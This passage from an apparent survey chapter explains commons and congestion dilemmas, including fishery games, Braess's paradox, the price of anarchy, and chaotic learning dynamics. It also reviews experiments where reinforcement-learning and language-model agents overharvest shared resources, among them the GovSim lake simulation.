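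*Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) analyses several fishers competing for fish that spread through a region. It proves that there is an equilibrium in which the total catch goes to zero as the number of fishers grows. This is worse than ordinary competition, where many fishers might each take a small share of a still useful catch. The paper also notes that games of this kind need not have a Nash equilibrium, so the proof has to show that one exists.

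The outcome depends on what the users can observe as well as on how fish grow. In the equilibrium derived above, every user sees the current stock and sets its catch accordingly. Amir and Nannerup compare this with a game in which the users commit at the outset to a complete schedule of catches and never look at the stock again. The equilibrium of that game is the planner's solution. Rivals whose catches are fixed in advance do not take more when a user leaves fish in the water, so that user keeps the full return.

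Surprisingly, better information makes the outcome worse. This result holds because the users affect one another only through the stock. If a large catch also lowered the market price, the advance schedules would no longer match the planner's solution. Random changes in growth would also make fixed schedules a poor guide to the actual stock.

More information can help again if users remember what the others did. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) gives conditions under which users can sustain the best outcome by holding back as long as everyone else does and returning to the overfishing equilibrium after a violation. However, *Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson, 1997) finds that for highly mobile fish and reasonable discount rates, such threats can sustain cooperation only among a fairly small number of users. That number is also sensitive to costs and the discount rate.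 The same fishery can therefore reach the planner's outcome or be severely overused, depending on what its users know and remember.

*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies when a resource can survive a growing number of greedy users. The members of each population choose between low and high consumption, and over time more of them adopt whichever currently gives the higher payoff. A decision-maker, such as a government or company, sets each population's policy. One population has a responsible policy, and its low consumers restore the resource at a maximum rate θ. In the other M populations, high consumption always gives the higher payoff, so everyone ends up choosing it. The decision-makers for these greedy populations control only how intensively their members extract, and each one's payoff is its extraction rate multiplied by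 the long-run level of the resource.

If the greedy populations together extract more than θ, the resource goes to zero. Infinitely many equilibria end this way, because when the others already extract more than θ, no single decision-maker can save the resource by stopping. Vahmian and Paarporn focus on equilibria in which the resource survives. They find one in which all greedy populations extract at the same rate, and then let M grow.

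Whether the resource lasts depends on the responsible population's incentives. Let d be what a member gains from low rather than high consumption when the resource is nearly gone and the other members consume little. Let t be what a member gains from high consumption when the resource is abundant. If d is positive, the resource level approaches d/(d + t) of its maximum, where members gain equally from low and high consumption. Vahmian and Paarporn's numerical examples use t = 2.1, so d = 0.8 gives a level of 28 percent and d = 0.2 gives 9 percent. If d is zero or negative, the level falls toward zero as more greedy populations join. In both cases, each greedy population's payoff shrinks to zero.

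The outcome in which the resource survives is precarious, though. With many greedy populations, total extraction is exactly θ, and any lasting increase destroys the resource. At θ, the model allows a range of long-run resource levels, starting at zero, and Vahmian and Paarporn assign the highest stable one. Decision-makers who found their extraction rates by trial and error would sometimes push the total above θ. A brief excess might do little harm, because the resource takes time to decline, but the equilibrium analysis does not cover that case.

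### Braess's paradox

A shared network recovers when traffic falls, so it cannot collapse like a fish stock, but adding capacity can make it slower. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968. The usual illustration, from *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012), has 4,000 drivers who travel from A to B every morning.

Drivers can travel from A to B through either C or D. The roads from A to C and from D to B are narrow, and each takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. The roads from C to B and from A to D are wide and always take 45 minutes. In *Selfish routing*, Nowé (2012) calculates that if 3,000 drivers go through C and 1,000 through D, the trips take 75 and 55 minutes. Drivers going through C therefore have a reason to switch to D. Switching no longer saves time when 2,000 drivers use each route, and every trip then takes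 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city builds a shortcut from C to D that takes no time at all. The first driver to use it travels from A to C, across to D and on to B in about 40 minutes, 25 minutes less than before. Others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on them, the narrow roads take 40 minutes each, compared with 45 on a wide road, so the shortcut is still every driver's best choice. Everyone's trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who returned alone to one of the old routes would need 85.

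This is a social pathology in Jensen and Lesser's sense. Each driver who takes the shortcut saves time, given what the others are doing, but slows the narrow roads for everyone else on them. Closing the shortcut would save every driver 15 minutes.

A planner would keep the shortcut open to only a few drivers. If 500 drivers used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the average trip would take about 64.7 minutes, the lowest average possible. The 500 would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5. Every driver on an old route would gain by switching to the shortcut, so the arrangement would not last without some rule or charge. Tittel, in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, describes the paradox as rare in street networks, so although the example shows that a new road can make traffic worse, it gives no reason to expect that one usually will.

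In 1995, Natalie Glance and Tad Hogg applied Braess's paradox to computational societies, which are groups of software agents on linked computers. These societies already suffered from thrashing and from data packets competing for network time, but programmers could address those problems by rewriting the protocols. Braess's paradox was subtler because adding resources could lower performance even when each agent chose well for itself. Glance and Hogg described it as a case in which distributed algorithms provably cannot reach the best global performance. They illustrated it with a computational ecosystem and a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions through selection and recombination.

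Their impossibility claim holds only if each agent minimises only its own cost. Distributed agents that also counted the delay they caused to others would have a reason to avoid the shortcut. *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox* reproduces the loss of throughput in simulated network routing and treats it as a problem of choosing what the agents optimise. Network engineers can also choose where to add capacity. According to *Avoiding the Braess paradox in non-cooperative networks* (1999), upgrades across the whole network avoid the paradox, whereas local upgrades risk it.

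### The price of anarchy

The standard measure of the harm done by selfish routing is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any arrangement could achieve. A value of 1 means selfish choices do no harm. In Braess's network, the ratio is 1 before the shortcut opens and 80/64.7, or about 1.24, afterwards.

Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so everybody uses it, and everybody takes an hour. If half the drivers used each road, half would take an hour and half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes, which is the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the average time when drivers choose for themselves to the lowest possible average, here 60/45, or 4/3.

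No network with linear delays can do worse than this. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) attributes the proof to Roughgarden and Tardos. Their bound applies when each driver is a negligible part of the total traffic. When each agent controls a noticeable share of the traffic, as a large network operator does, the bound rises to 5/2.

The price of anarchy also depends on how delays grow with traffic. If the congestible road in the small network took x¹⁰ hours instead of x, everybody would still use it and take an hour. A planner could send about 21 percent of the drivers to the other road, and the remaining 79 percent would then take less than six minutes. The average would drop to about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy would be 3.5. As delays become steeper, the price of anarchy can grow without limit. Shared computers often slow down sharply near full capacity, so the lower figure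 of 4/3 may not apply to them.

These are worst cases, and actual networks may do better. *When is selfish routing bad?* proves that, for a broad class of delay functions, the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, meaning that selfish and planned routes have nearly the same total travel time. In light traffic, this is because drivers hardly affect one another. The paper also cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore, using a measure that can only overstate the true value, so selfish routing would add at most about 22% to total travel time there.

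### What successful learning guarantees

An equilibrium is only a prediction about learning agents if they reach it. One way to find out is to assume that each agent learns successfully, in a precise sense, and see what follows for the group. The usual definition of success compares an agent with the best single action it could have taken throughout. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, define regret in this way:

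regret = the agent's total cost − the total cost of the best fixed action over the same rounds

Suppose a driver spends 7,000 minutes on the road over 100 days, but would have spent 6,500 by taking the bridge every day. The driver's regret is 500 minutes, or 5 minutes a day. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, no matter what the other agents do. The comparison uses the traffic that occurred and does not account for how others would have reacted if the driver had behaved differently.

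This guarantee implies that cooperation breaks down in the public goods game. With four players and k = 2, a player always gets half a unit less by contributing its unit than by keeping it. If it contributes in a fraction f of the rounds, its average regret is f/2. Regret can go to zero only if f does, so no-regret learners must almost entirely stop contributing. This happens even if they do not know the rules of the game or anything about one another, and improving their own results more reliably would only make the bad outcome more certain.

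The same argument applies to Braess's network. On any day a driver avoids the shortcut, the trip takes at least 5 minutes longer than if the driver had taken it. Drivers with no regret must therefore take the shortcut on nearly all days, so the average trip approaches 80 minutes.

In routing games, no-regret learning also limits the damage. Tim Roughgarden proved that price-of-anarchy bounds for a large class of games, including routing games, apply to the long-run average outcome of no-regret learners, even if their choices never settle. When delays are linear and each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, average travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum. The public goods game has no comparable fixed limit, because each player receives k units if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does, a ratio that grows with k.

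The guarantee is much less informative about the fish stock. Taking less in past seasons would have left more fish, and rivals who respond to the stock would have caught some of them. The regret formula leaves out both effects, so an agent could have no regret in this sense and still have managed the stock badly.

### Cycles and chaos

Many learning rules that work for a single agent fail to settle when several agents learn at once. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield analyse a simple form of reinforcement learning. An agent remembers how much reward each action has brought and chooses actions with larger remembered rewards more often. If its memory is imperfect, older rewards fade. The probability of an action grows at a rate that depends on how far its reward exceeds the agent's average. Forgetting counteracts this by making the agent's choices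 more random.

An agent with good memory, learning alone in a fixed environment, ends up choosing the best action. Two such agents playing rock-paper-scissors instead keep adapting to each other's latest habits. With perfect memory, nothing damps these adjustments, and Sato and colleagues find that play can become chaotic, so that tiny differences in the players' starting habits lead to quite different sequences of play. With imperfect memory, the agents may settle into a repeating cycle or again behave chaotically. In some cases the equations rule out reaching the Nash equilibrium even in the limit.

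None of this lowers total payoff in rock-paper-scissors, where one player's loss is always the other's gain. Cycling does lower it when agents need to spread out over several resources. In *Effects of Local Information on Group Behavior*, Roychowdhury et al. consider agents that choose among identical resources whose payoff falls as use rises. They cite earlier work by Kephart, Hogg and Huberman in which agents moved back and forth between resources without using them effectively. They ask whether giving each agent less information might help, since agents that all see the same idle resource will all move to it.

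Chotibut and colleagues prove how bad this can get. In the simplest version of their model, N drivers choose between two identical roads, and each road costs half a unit for every driver on it. An even split is both the only equilibrium and the best possible outcome, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a widely used algorithm that multiplies the probability of each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's latest cost, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate ε sets how strongly a single day's traffic affects the next choice. If x is the fraction of drivers on the first road today, tomorrow's fraction is

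x / (x + (1 − x)eᵐ⁽ˣ⁻¹ᐟ²⁾), where m = N ln(1/(1 − ε))

The drivers converge to an even split if m is at most 8. Above that, so many leave the crowded road that the other becomes even more crowded the next day. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 800 drivers. The formula gives the following results when 60 percent of drivers start on the first road.

| Day | Share on the first road, 400 drivers | Share on the first road, 2,000 drivers |
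|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 99% |

The 2,000 drivers keep switching roads forever, nearly all at the same time. With an even split, each driver's travel time would be 500 units a day, but it is about 986. As the number of drivers grows, travel time approaches twice the optimum, the maximum possible with two identical roads. A game can therefore produce a larger loss than the 4/3 bound permits, even when its equilibrium is perfectly efficient.

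If the roads differ, so that the equilibrium is no longer an even split, enough traffic always produces chaos. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to networks with more than two routes, to steeper delays, to drivers with different characteristics, and to finite groups of drivers.

Over many days, each of the two identical roads carries exactly half the traffic, as it would at equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average always matches the equilibrium, even when the daily flows are chaotic. An operator who looked only at monthly totals would therefore see a balanced network and miss the excess travel time. That excess depends on how far the daily flows vary around the average, so the operator would have to track this variation as well.

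The drivers do badly even by their own measure. Anyone who picked one road and stayed on it would find it nearly empty every other day and have an average travel time of about 500 units, half that of the others. The drivers therefore have high regret, so the 4/3 guarantee for no-regret learners does not apply to them. The pattern matches Jensen and Lesser's cycling, but it meets their requirement that local performance improve only loosely, because each change is a sensible response to yesterday's traffic but leaves no one better off today.

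Multiplicative weights can be a no-regret algorithm if the learning rate shrinks over time, and its guarantee then eventually applies if the number of drivers is fixed. Chotibut and colleagues show that the guarantee may take effect only after a very long period of chaos with high costs, and never if the number of drivers keeps growing as the learning rate falls. A simpler solution follows from the formula. m rises with N only because the costs do, so drivers who divided each cost by the total traffic before updating would keep m small and settle on the even split. They would have to know the total traffic, and they would adapt more slowly.

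With the same two roads and the same payoffs, drivers who learn cautiously reach the best outcome, while drivers who learn quickly come close to the worst. Researchers can prove this because they specified the drivers' update rule as a short formula. A neural network trained on several goals at once, or a language model that reads an account of yesterday's traffic, doesn't follow such a formula. Researchers can use the theorems to decide which failures to look for in these agents, but they can only find out whether those failures occur by running the agents.

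## Experiments with reinforcement learners

No-regret learners stop contributing to a public good, but the regret formula leaves out how other agents would respond if a learner behaved differently. Reinforcement learners that remember earlier rounds can learn from those responses, and in some experiments pairs of them have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation has been harder to achieve in larger groups that share a resource.

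### Pairs of Q-learners

Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, had pairs of Q-learners play eight games with two actions each. Each agent's Q-table held separate values for each outcome of the previous round, so an agent could learn one response to mutual cooperation and another to a partner's defection. Kimbrough and Lu ran every setting 100 times, with 200,000 rounds each time, and counted the outcomes in the last 100 rounds of each run.

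In their prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 units, and a player who cooperated while the other defected got nothing. They varied the other two payoffs. They also compared agents that always explored in 1 percent of rounds with agents that explored widely at first and gradually cut back to 1 percent.

| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff for mutual defection | Mutual cooperation, constant exploration | Mutual cooperation, declining exploration |
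|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 | 0.05 | 94% | 93% |
| 4 | 1 | 57% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 3.05 | 2.95 | 0% | 0% |

Research on the prisoner's dilemma most often uses payoffs of 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. With these payoffs, the agents whose exploration declined earned about 1.4 units a round, somewhat more than they would have earned by always defecting but less than half of what they could have earned. Kimbrough and Lu concluded that "Pareto beats Nash", meaning that agents tend to reach outcomes that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else, even when these are not equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is true only if defecting alone earns little more than mutual cooperation and mutual defection earns much less.

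Their other games support the claim further. In three of them, one player had an action that always yielded more in a single round. That player received 0.2 units at the equilibrium and 0.7 at the best joint outcome, though it could have had 0.8 by switching. The pairs chose the joint outcome in 88 to 94 percent of the late rounds. In an assurance game, restraint by both players is itself an equilibrium, worth 5 units to each. The pairs reached it about nine times in ten when the safe alternative yielded 1 unit, but only about half the time or less when it yielded 3.

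Memory may explain this cooperation. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else. With the standard payoffs and Kimbrough and Lu's discount factor of 0.95, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. Defecting earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 0.95 × 20 = 24. A Q-learner can learn this difference because its estimates include future rewards. But constant defection is worth 100 against a partner that always cooperates, so an agent that never retaliates teaches the other to exploit it.

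Kimbrough and Lu report how often their agents cooperated but not which policies they had learned, so this remains a plausible account. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) connects Q-learning with a policy of this kind, grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. In its simulations, a formula for how grim trigger evolves in a population gives the boundary between parameter settings that favour cooperation and those that do not.

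According to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, researchers disagree about the conditions under which independent learners come to cooperate. The question also matters to regulators who want to prevent collusion between pricing programs.

### Drifting into cooperation

Michael Macy and Andreas Flache (2002) obtained cooperation from agents that did not remember the previous round's moves at all. Each agent had only a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, which is the payoff it treated as satisfactory. If an action paid more than the aspiration, the agent became more likely to repeat it, and if it paid less, the agent became less likely to. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model. Its update has two steps:

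stimulus = (payoff − aspiration) / (largest gap between any payoff and the aspiration)

q ← q + l × stimulus × (1 − q) if the stimulus is positive, or q + l × stimulus × q if it is negative

Here q is the probability of the action just taken and l is the learning rate. Macy and Flache extensively studied a case in which the payoffs are 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, and the aspiration is 2.

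When the players' moves match, both become more likely to cooperate. Mutual cooperation satisfies them, so they tend to repeat it, and mutual defection disappoints them, so they tend to abandon it. When the moves differ, the defector is satisfied and the cooperator is not, so both become more likely to defect. If both cooperate with probability p, a match raises p by l(1 − p)/2 and a mismatch lowers it by lp. Matches occur with probability p² + (1 − p)² and mismatches with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average change is zero when

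(1 − p)² = 3p²

This gives p ≈ 0.37. Agents near this point earn about 1.7 units a round, and on average, learning keeps them there.

The agents can escape by chance if their choices match several times in a row. With a learning rate of 0.5, each round in which their choices match closes a quarter of the distance to certain cooperation, so four in a row raise each agent's probability of cooperating from 37 to about 80 percent. The chance that the next four rounds all match is about 9 percent. At 80 percent, mutual cooperation is the most likely outcome, and each round of it makes the next more likely. Macy called this process "stochastic collusion" (Flache and Macy, 2006, *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*). A single defection would still cut both agents' probabilities of cooperating roughly in half, but Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two agents who each cooperate with 90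 percent probability have about a 44 percent chance of never defecting again.

Slow learners rarely get such a lucky run. At a learning rate of 1/16, it takes about 36 matches in a row to reach 80 percent, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Imperfect sequences can also work, but they are very unlikely too. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated each learning rate 1,000 times. At 0.5, the agents were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds, while at 1/16 they were still near 37 percent after about 2.1 million. In the routing game of Chotibut and colleagues, by contrast, quick learning caused the losses that cautious learning avoided, so no learning speed is safe in every game.

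The cooperation is also fragile. Izquierdo and colleagues made each agent occasionally choose the wrong action. One mistake in a thousand moves was enough to break up long runs of cooperation, and the slower the agents learned, the longer they took to return to it. When the aspiration was 0.5, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfied the agents. Pairs that started at 90 percent cooperation settled on mutual defection about 30 percent of the time. When the agents could also make mistakes, mutual defection appeared to be the only outcome that lasted.

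These agents cooperate partly because they do not look for the highest payoff. An agent in steady mutual cooperation could earn 4 by defecting, but the 3 it earns by cooperating is already satisfactory. Flache and Macy suggest that such simple rules may lead agents out of social traps more effectively than sophisticated rules.

### From pairs to groups

Both routes to cooperation become harder in larger groups. The lucky run depends on everyone cooperating at the same time. If each agent cooperates 37 percent of the time, two agents both cooperate in about one round in seven, but seven agents all cooperate in only about one round in a thousand. Retaliation also becomes less precise, because an agent that defects to punish one member of a group also hurts those who cooperated, and they may respond by defecting.

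Laboratory experiments with people show a similar effect of group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, varied the number of players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas while keeping the main payoffs the same. Cooperation fell as groups grew, even though it required no more patience to be an equilibrium than in smaller groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to greater uncertainty about what the others will do. People bring expectations to the game that a Q-learner lacks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about programs.

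Collective outcomes depend on how many agents interact at once, not on how many exist. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) compares selfish learners in fixed pairs with learners that meet different partners from a population. When agents had some flexibility in choosing partners, large populations could reach the best payoffs in repeated social dilemmas, and the number of learning steps each agent needed stayed finite as the population grew. An agent that can leave a bad partner can respond to defection without harming anyone else, but agents that share a fish stock or processor do not have this option.

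### Sequential social dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma reduces cooperation to a single choice. In a sequential social dilemma, also known as a Markov social dilemma, agents take many small actions in an environment that changes as they act. Researchers therefore classify whole policies, rather than single actions, as cooperative (such as harvesting with restraint) or defecting (such as harvesting everything available).

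Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, give three conditions for a Markov social dilemma. Total reward must be higher whenever an agent uses a cooperative policy instead of a defecting one. Each agent must sometimes be able to gain by defecting. All agents must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. The researchers usually train agents to find the cooperative and defecting policies, because a grid world has too many possible policies to list.

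### Overharvesting and recovery

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Agents moved around a grid and received a reward for each apple they collected. An apple could grow back only if other apples remained within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth at each step |
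|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

An agent that thins out a patch therefore slows its regrowth, and one that takes the last apple stops regrowth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent saw only the part of the grid around and ahead of it. It learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates Q(s, a) because there are too many situations to store separately. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units.

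A lone agent on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally, leaving enough apples for the patch to recover. Poor planning alone is therefore a less likely explanation for what happened in groups. But the groups harvested a different, larger map, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents.

The group's results went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents harvested poorly. They wandered at random and then learned to head for dense patches. Apples stayed plentiful, and total reward was close to the highest it would reach. In the second phase, the agents became good enough to strip the map. By about halfway through an episode, no apples were left and none could grow back. At the worst point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

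Learning itself produced this social pathology, because each agent became better at collecting apples and together they left fewer to collect. Their individual rewards fell too, so a researcher watching only one agent's reward might have concluded that the agent had forgotten how to harvest. Perolat and colleagues avoided this mistake by also tracking when in the episode agents collected apples, how equally they shared them and how often they attacked one another.

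From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents had started firing a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing brought no direct reward, and early in training, when apples were abundant, the agents had learned not to fire. Once apples became scarce, removing a rival left more for the agent that fired. The agents then learned to fire even when apples were less scarce. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back, and total reward rose slightly above its starting level.

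Perolat and colleagues checked this explanation by training agents without the beam. Those agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, and their final harvest was much less sustainable. This is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery in this environment, because it was the main difference between the two experiments. The timing of the phases is less informative, since it depends on how quickly these agents learned. If the researchers had stopped training at episode 1,500, the collapse would have looked permanent.

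### Territory and inequality

The beam also allowed an agent to keep others out. In another experiment with twelve agents, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of them. That agent learned to defend a small territory, where it generally kept the apples growing, and it collected more apples than the other eleven, which stripped most of the rest of the map. Like the owner of Hardin's fenced ranch, it benefited from restraint because nobody else could take what it left.

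When all twelve agents had the beam, the layout of the map determined how equally they shared the reward. On maps with walled areas that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the reward for a long time. If all the areas were equally productive, the others eventually caught up, but if one area was richer, they never did. This advantage disappeared when the areas had extra entrances or no walls.

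Conflict helped the harvest, but the agents had no incentive to limit it to a useful amount. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents trained to use the beam with agents trained not to. After 3,000 episodes, those that fired earned more than those that did not, whatever the mix, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to fire. Average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire, so the beam had relieved the first dilemma but created a second one.

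### Group size

Willis and colleagues used Commons Harvest, a later game with a similar regrowth rule, in which apples grow in four large patches and two small ones. The game belongs to Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multi-agent learning. Their agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly and limits how much each update can change them.

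Training started with one agent and added another at each stage until there were seven, with 9,000 episodes per stage. The experiment was run five times from different random starting points. Groups of two, three and four sustained a good apple harvest in all five runs. With five, six and seven agents, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate every apple and nothing grew back. A lone agent collected more apples than any group did in total.

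Willis and colleagues attribute the threshold to how the damage is divided. As on Hardin's pasture, each agent bears a smaller share of it as the group grows. With five agents, that share had apparently become small enough to make overharvesting worthwhile.

The experiment does not fully isolate this cause. Each stage added agents but no patches, so crowding also increased, and agents in the later stages had trained for longer. Willis and colleagues partly addressed the difference in training time by putting agents that had trained alone straight into the full group. These agents also failed to cooperate, so adding agents gradually cannot be the whole reason cooperation collapsed at seven. But the threshold, between four and five agents, may depend on the map and the training schedule.

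### How much reward must agents share?

Willis and colleagues also measured how far apart the agents' interests and the group's interests were. They let each agent keep a fraction s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. If Rᵢ is what agent i earns in an episode, its reward after the exchange is

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

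If s is 1, agents are fully self-interested. If s is 1/n, each agent receives an equal share of the total reward, which is the team reward that Wolpert and Tumer considered. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. If this level is low, agents must give up much of their reward before cooperation is worthwhile.

The four-player public goods game that doubles contributions has a self-interest level of one half. Contributing one unit lowers the contributor's own reward by half a unit and raises the other three players' rewards by 1.5 units in total. Under reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so contributing changes the contributor's reward by −0.5s + [(1 − s)/3] × 1.5 = 0.5 − s. Contributing therefore increases an agent's reward whenever agents keep less than half of their rewards.

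Nobody can do this calculation directly for a grid world, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They started with the seven agents that had learned to overharvest, lowered s in steps, and trained the agents further at each step. They looked for the largest s at which the total harvest was not statistically worse than the best they had measured.

| Share of own reward each agent kept | Average total harvest in Commons Harvest |
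|---|---|
| 46% | 208 |
| 33% | 295 |
| 29% | 540 |
| 25% | 510 |
| 22% | 524 |

The harvest recovered fully only once agents kept 29 percent of their rewards and gave away the other 70 percent or so. With seven agents, this was split among the six others, so each agent still valued its own apple two and a half times as much as an apple collected by someone else.

The recovery is strong evidence that the externality caused the collapse, since the rewards changed while the map and the learning method stayed the same. The precise figure is less certain, because it comes from five repetitions and because agents that had trained alone, before learning to overharvest, also came to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly. The estimate therefore applies to ending overharvesting once agents have learned it, and preventing it may take less.

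Even a full team reward did not produce the best harvest. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven agents would have earned more if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood in an empty corner. The team reward made the agents' interests identical, so the remaining loss came from the difficulty of coordinating.

A second game, Clean Up, tests whether agents will maintain a resource. Apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, but cleaning takes time that an agent could spend collecting them. The self-interest level was between 25 and 29 percent, slightly lower than in Commons Harvest. In a recorded run before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river until apples appeared, then left to collect them and returned only when pollution had stopped the growth. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time, collecting no apples but receiving a share of everyone else's.

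### A learning failure that resembled a dilemma

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, reward exchange did not help. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, which gave 1 unit to the eater, or green ones, which gave 2 units divided equally among everybody, or 0.4 units each. Agents trained together from the start ate almost only red ones. Willis and colleagues found that an agent could get more reward for itself by eating green mushrooms, so the game was not a real social dilemma. Eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow, and the others would later eat the new green ones and share the reward.

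The agents had failed to learn what was in their own interest because the benefit came many steps after the action that caused it. They learned it when Willis and colleagues added players one at a time. With two players, a green mushroom immediately gives its eater 1 unit of reward, the same as a red one, so agents had no early reason to avoid green mushrooms and could discover their later benefits. Better training solved the problem without changing the rewards. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, the seven agents still overharvested after more training with the original rewards.

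## Experiments with language-model agents on depletable resources

Agents built on language models usually adapt without training. The developer fixes the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before the experiment starts, so an agent's behaviour changes only because the text it reads changes. That text may contain a record of earlier catches, a conversation with other agents, or only the current state of the resource. Users can also adapt, more slowly, by switching to a model or instruction that has earned more for somebody else.

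Language-model agents and reinforcement learners start with different information, which affects how far the results apply to learners. A reinforcement learner in a grid world starts with no information about the value of an apple and learns overuse or restraint from reward alone. A language model starts with whatever it learned from text about fisheries, fairness and neighbours, so its training already influences its first move. If a group of such agents empties a lake in the first month, adaptation did not cause the harm, because no agent had yet seen the results of its actions. The case also falls outside Jensen and Lesser's definition of a social pathology, which requires agents that have improved. The experiments are more informative about learners when agents respond to earlier rounds, and most informative when resource users copy successful strategies.

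### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a test called GovSim that several later studies have adapted. Five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The simulation then publishes all the catches, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

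When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. Suppose one of them takes 20 instead. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and the group must cut its next catch from 50 tons to 30 to refill the lake. If the agents share that cut equally, each gives up 4 tons. The one that overfished is then 6 tons ahead, each of the other four is 4 tons behind, and the group has lost 10 tons overall. An owner with sole use of the lake would gain 10 tons and then lose 20, so it would have no reason to overfish.

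Agents therefore have an incentive to overfish, but a collapse can also have other causes. An agent may misjudge how many fish the group can catch without depleting the lake. It may also expect the others to take any fish it leaves, which would make leaving them pointless.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each scenario five times. The table lists the models that lasted the full year in at least one run.

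| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived | Average total catch per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 32 |

Most of the others exhausted the resource in about a month, and each agent ended up with roughly 20 of a possible 120 units.

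When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents based on four of the better models from talking to each other, overuse rose by 22 percent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. These agreements were not binding, so an agent in a prisoner's dilemma would still have had a reason to break them, though in an assurance game a promise can be enough to secure cooperation. Discussion can also spread a correct calculation from one agent to the rest, so this result alone doesn't show which problem discussion solved.

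In another test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to establish a norm. The newcomer had not seen those months and was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, so one selfish agent that didn't know the norm was enough to do damage.

The other test left the agents' objectives and incentives unchanged. It added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent caught 29 units more. Piatti and colleagues present this as universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to work out, so the number may have contributed as much to the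 gain as the moral reasoning did.

The models had trouble working out a sustainable harvest on their own. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a harvest outside the simulation, with no group to interact with, they chose the sustainable action at most 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also survived much longer in the game.

### The same arithmetic in a different story

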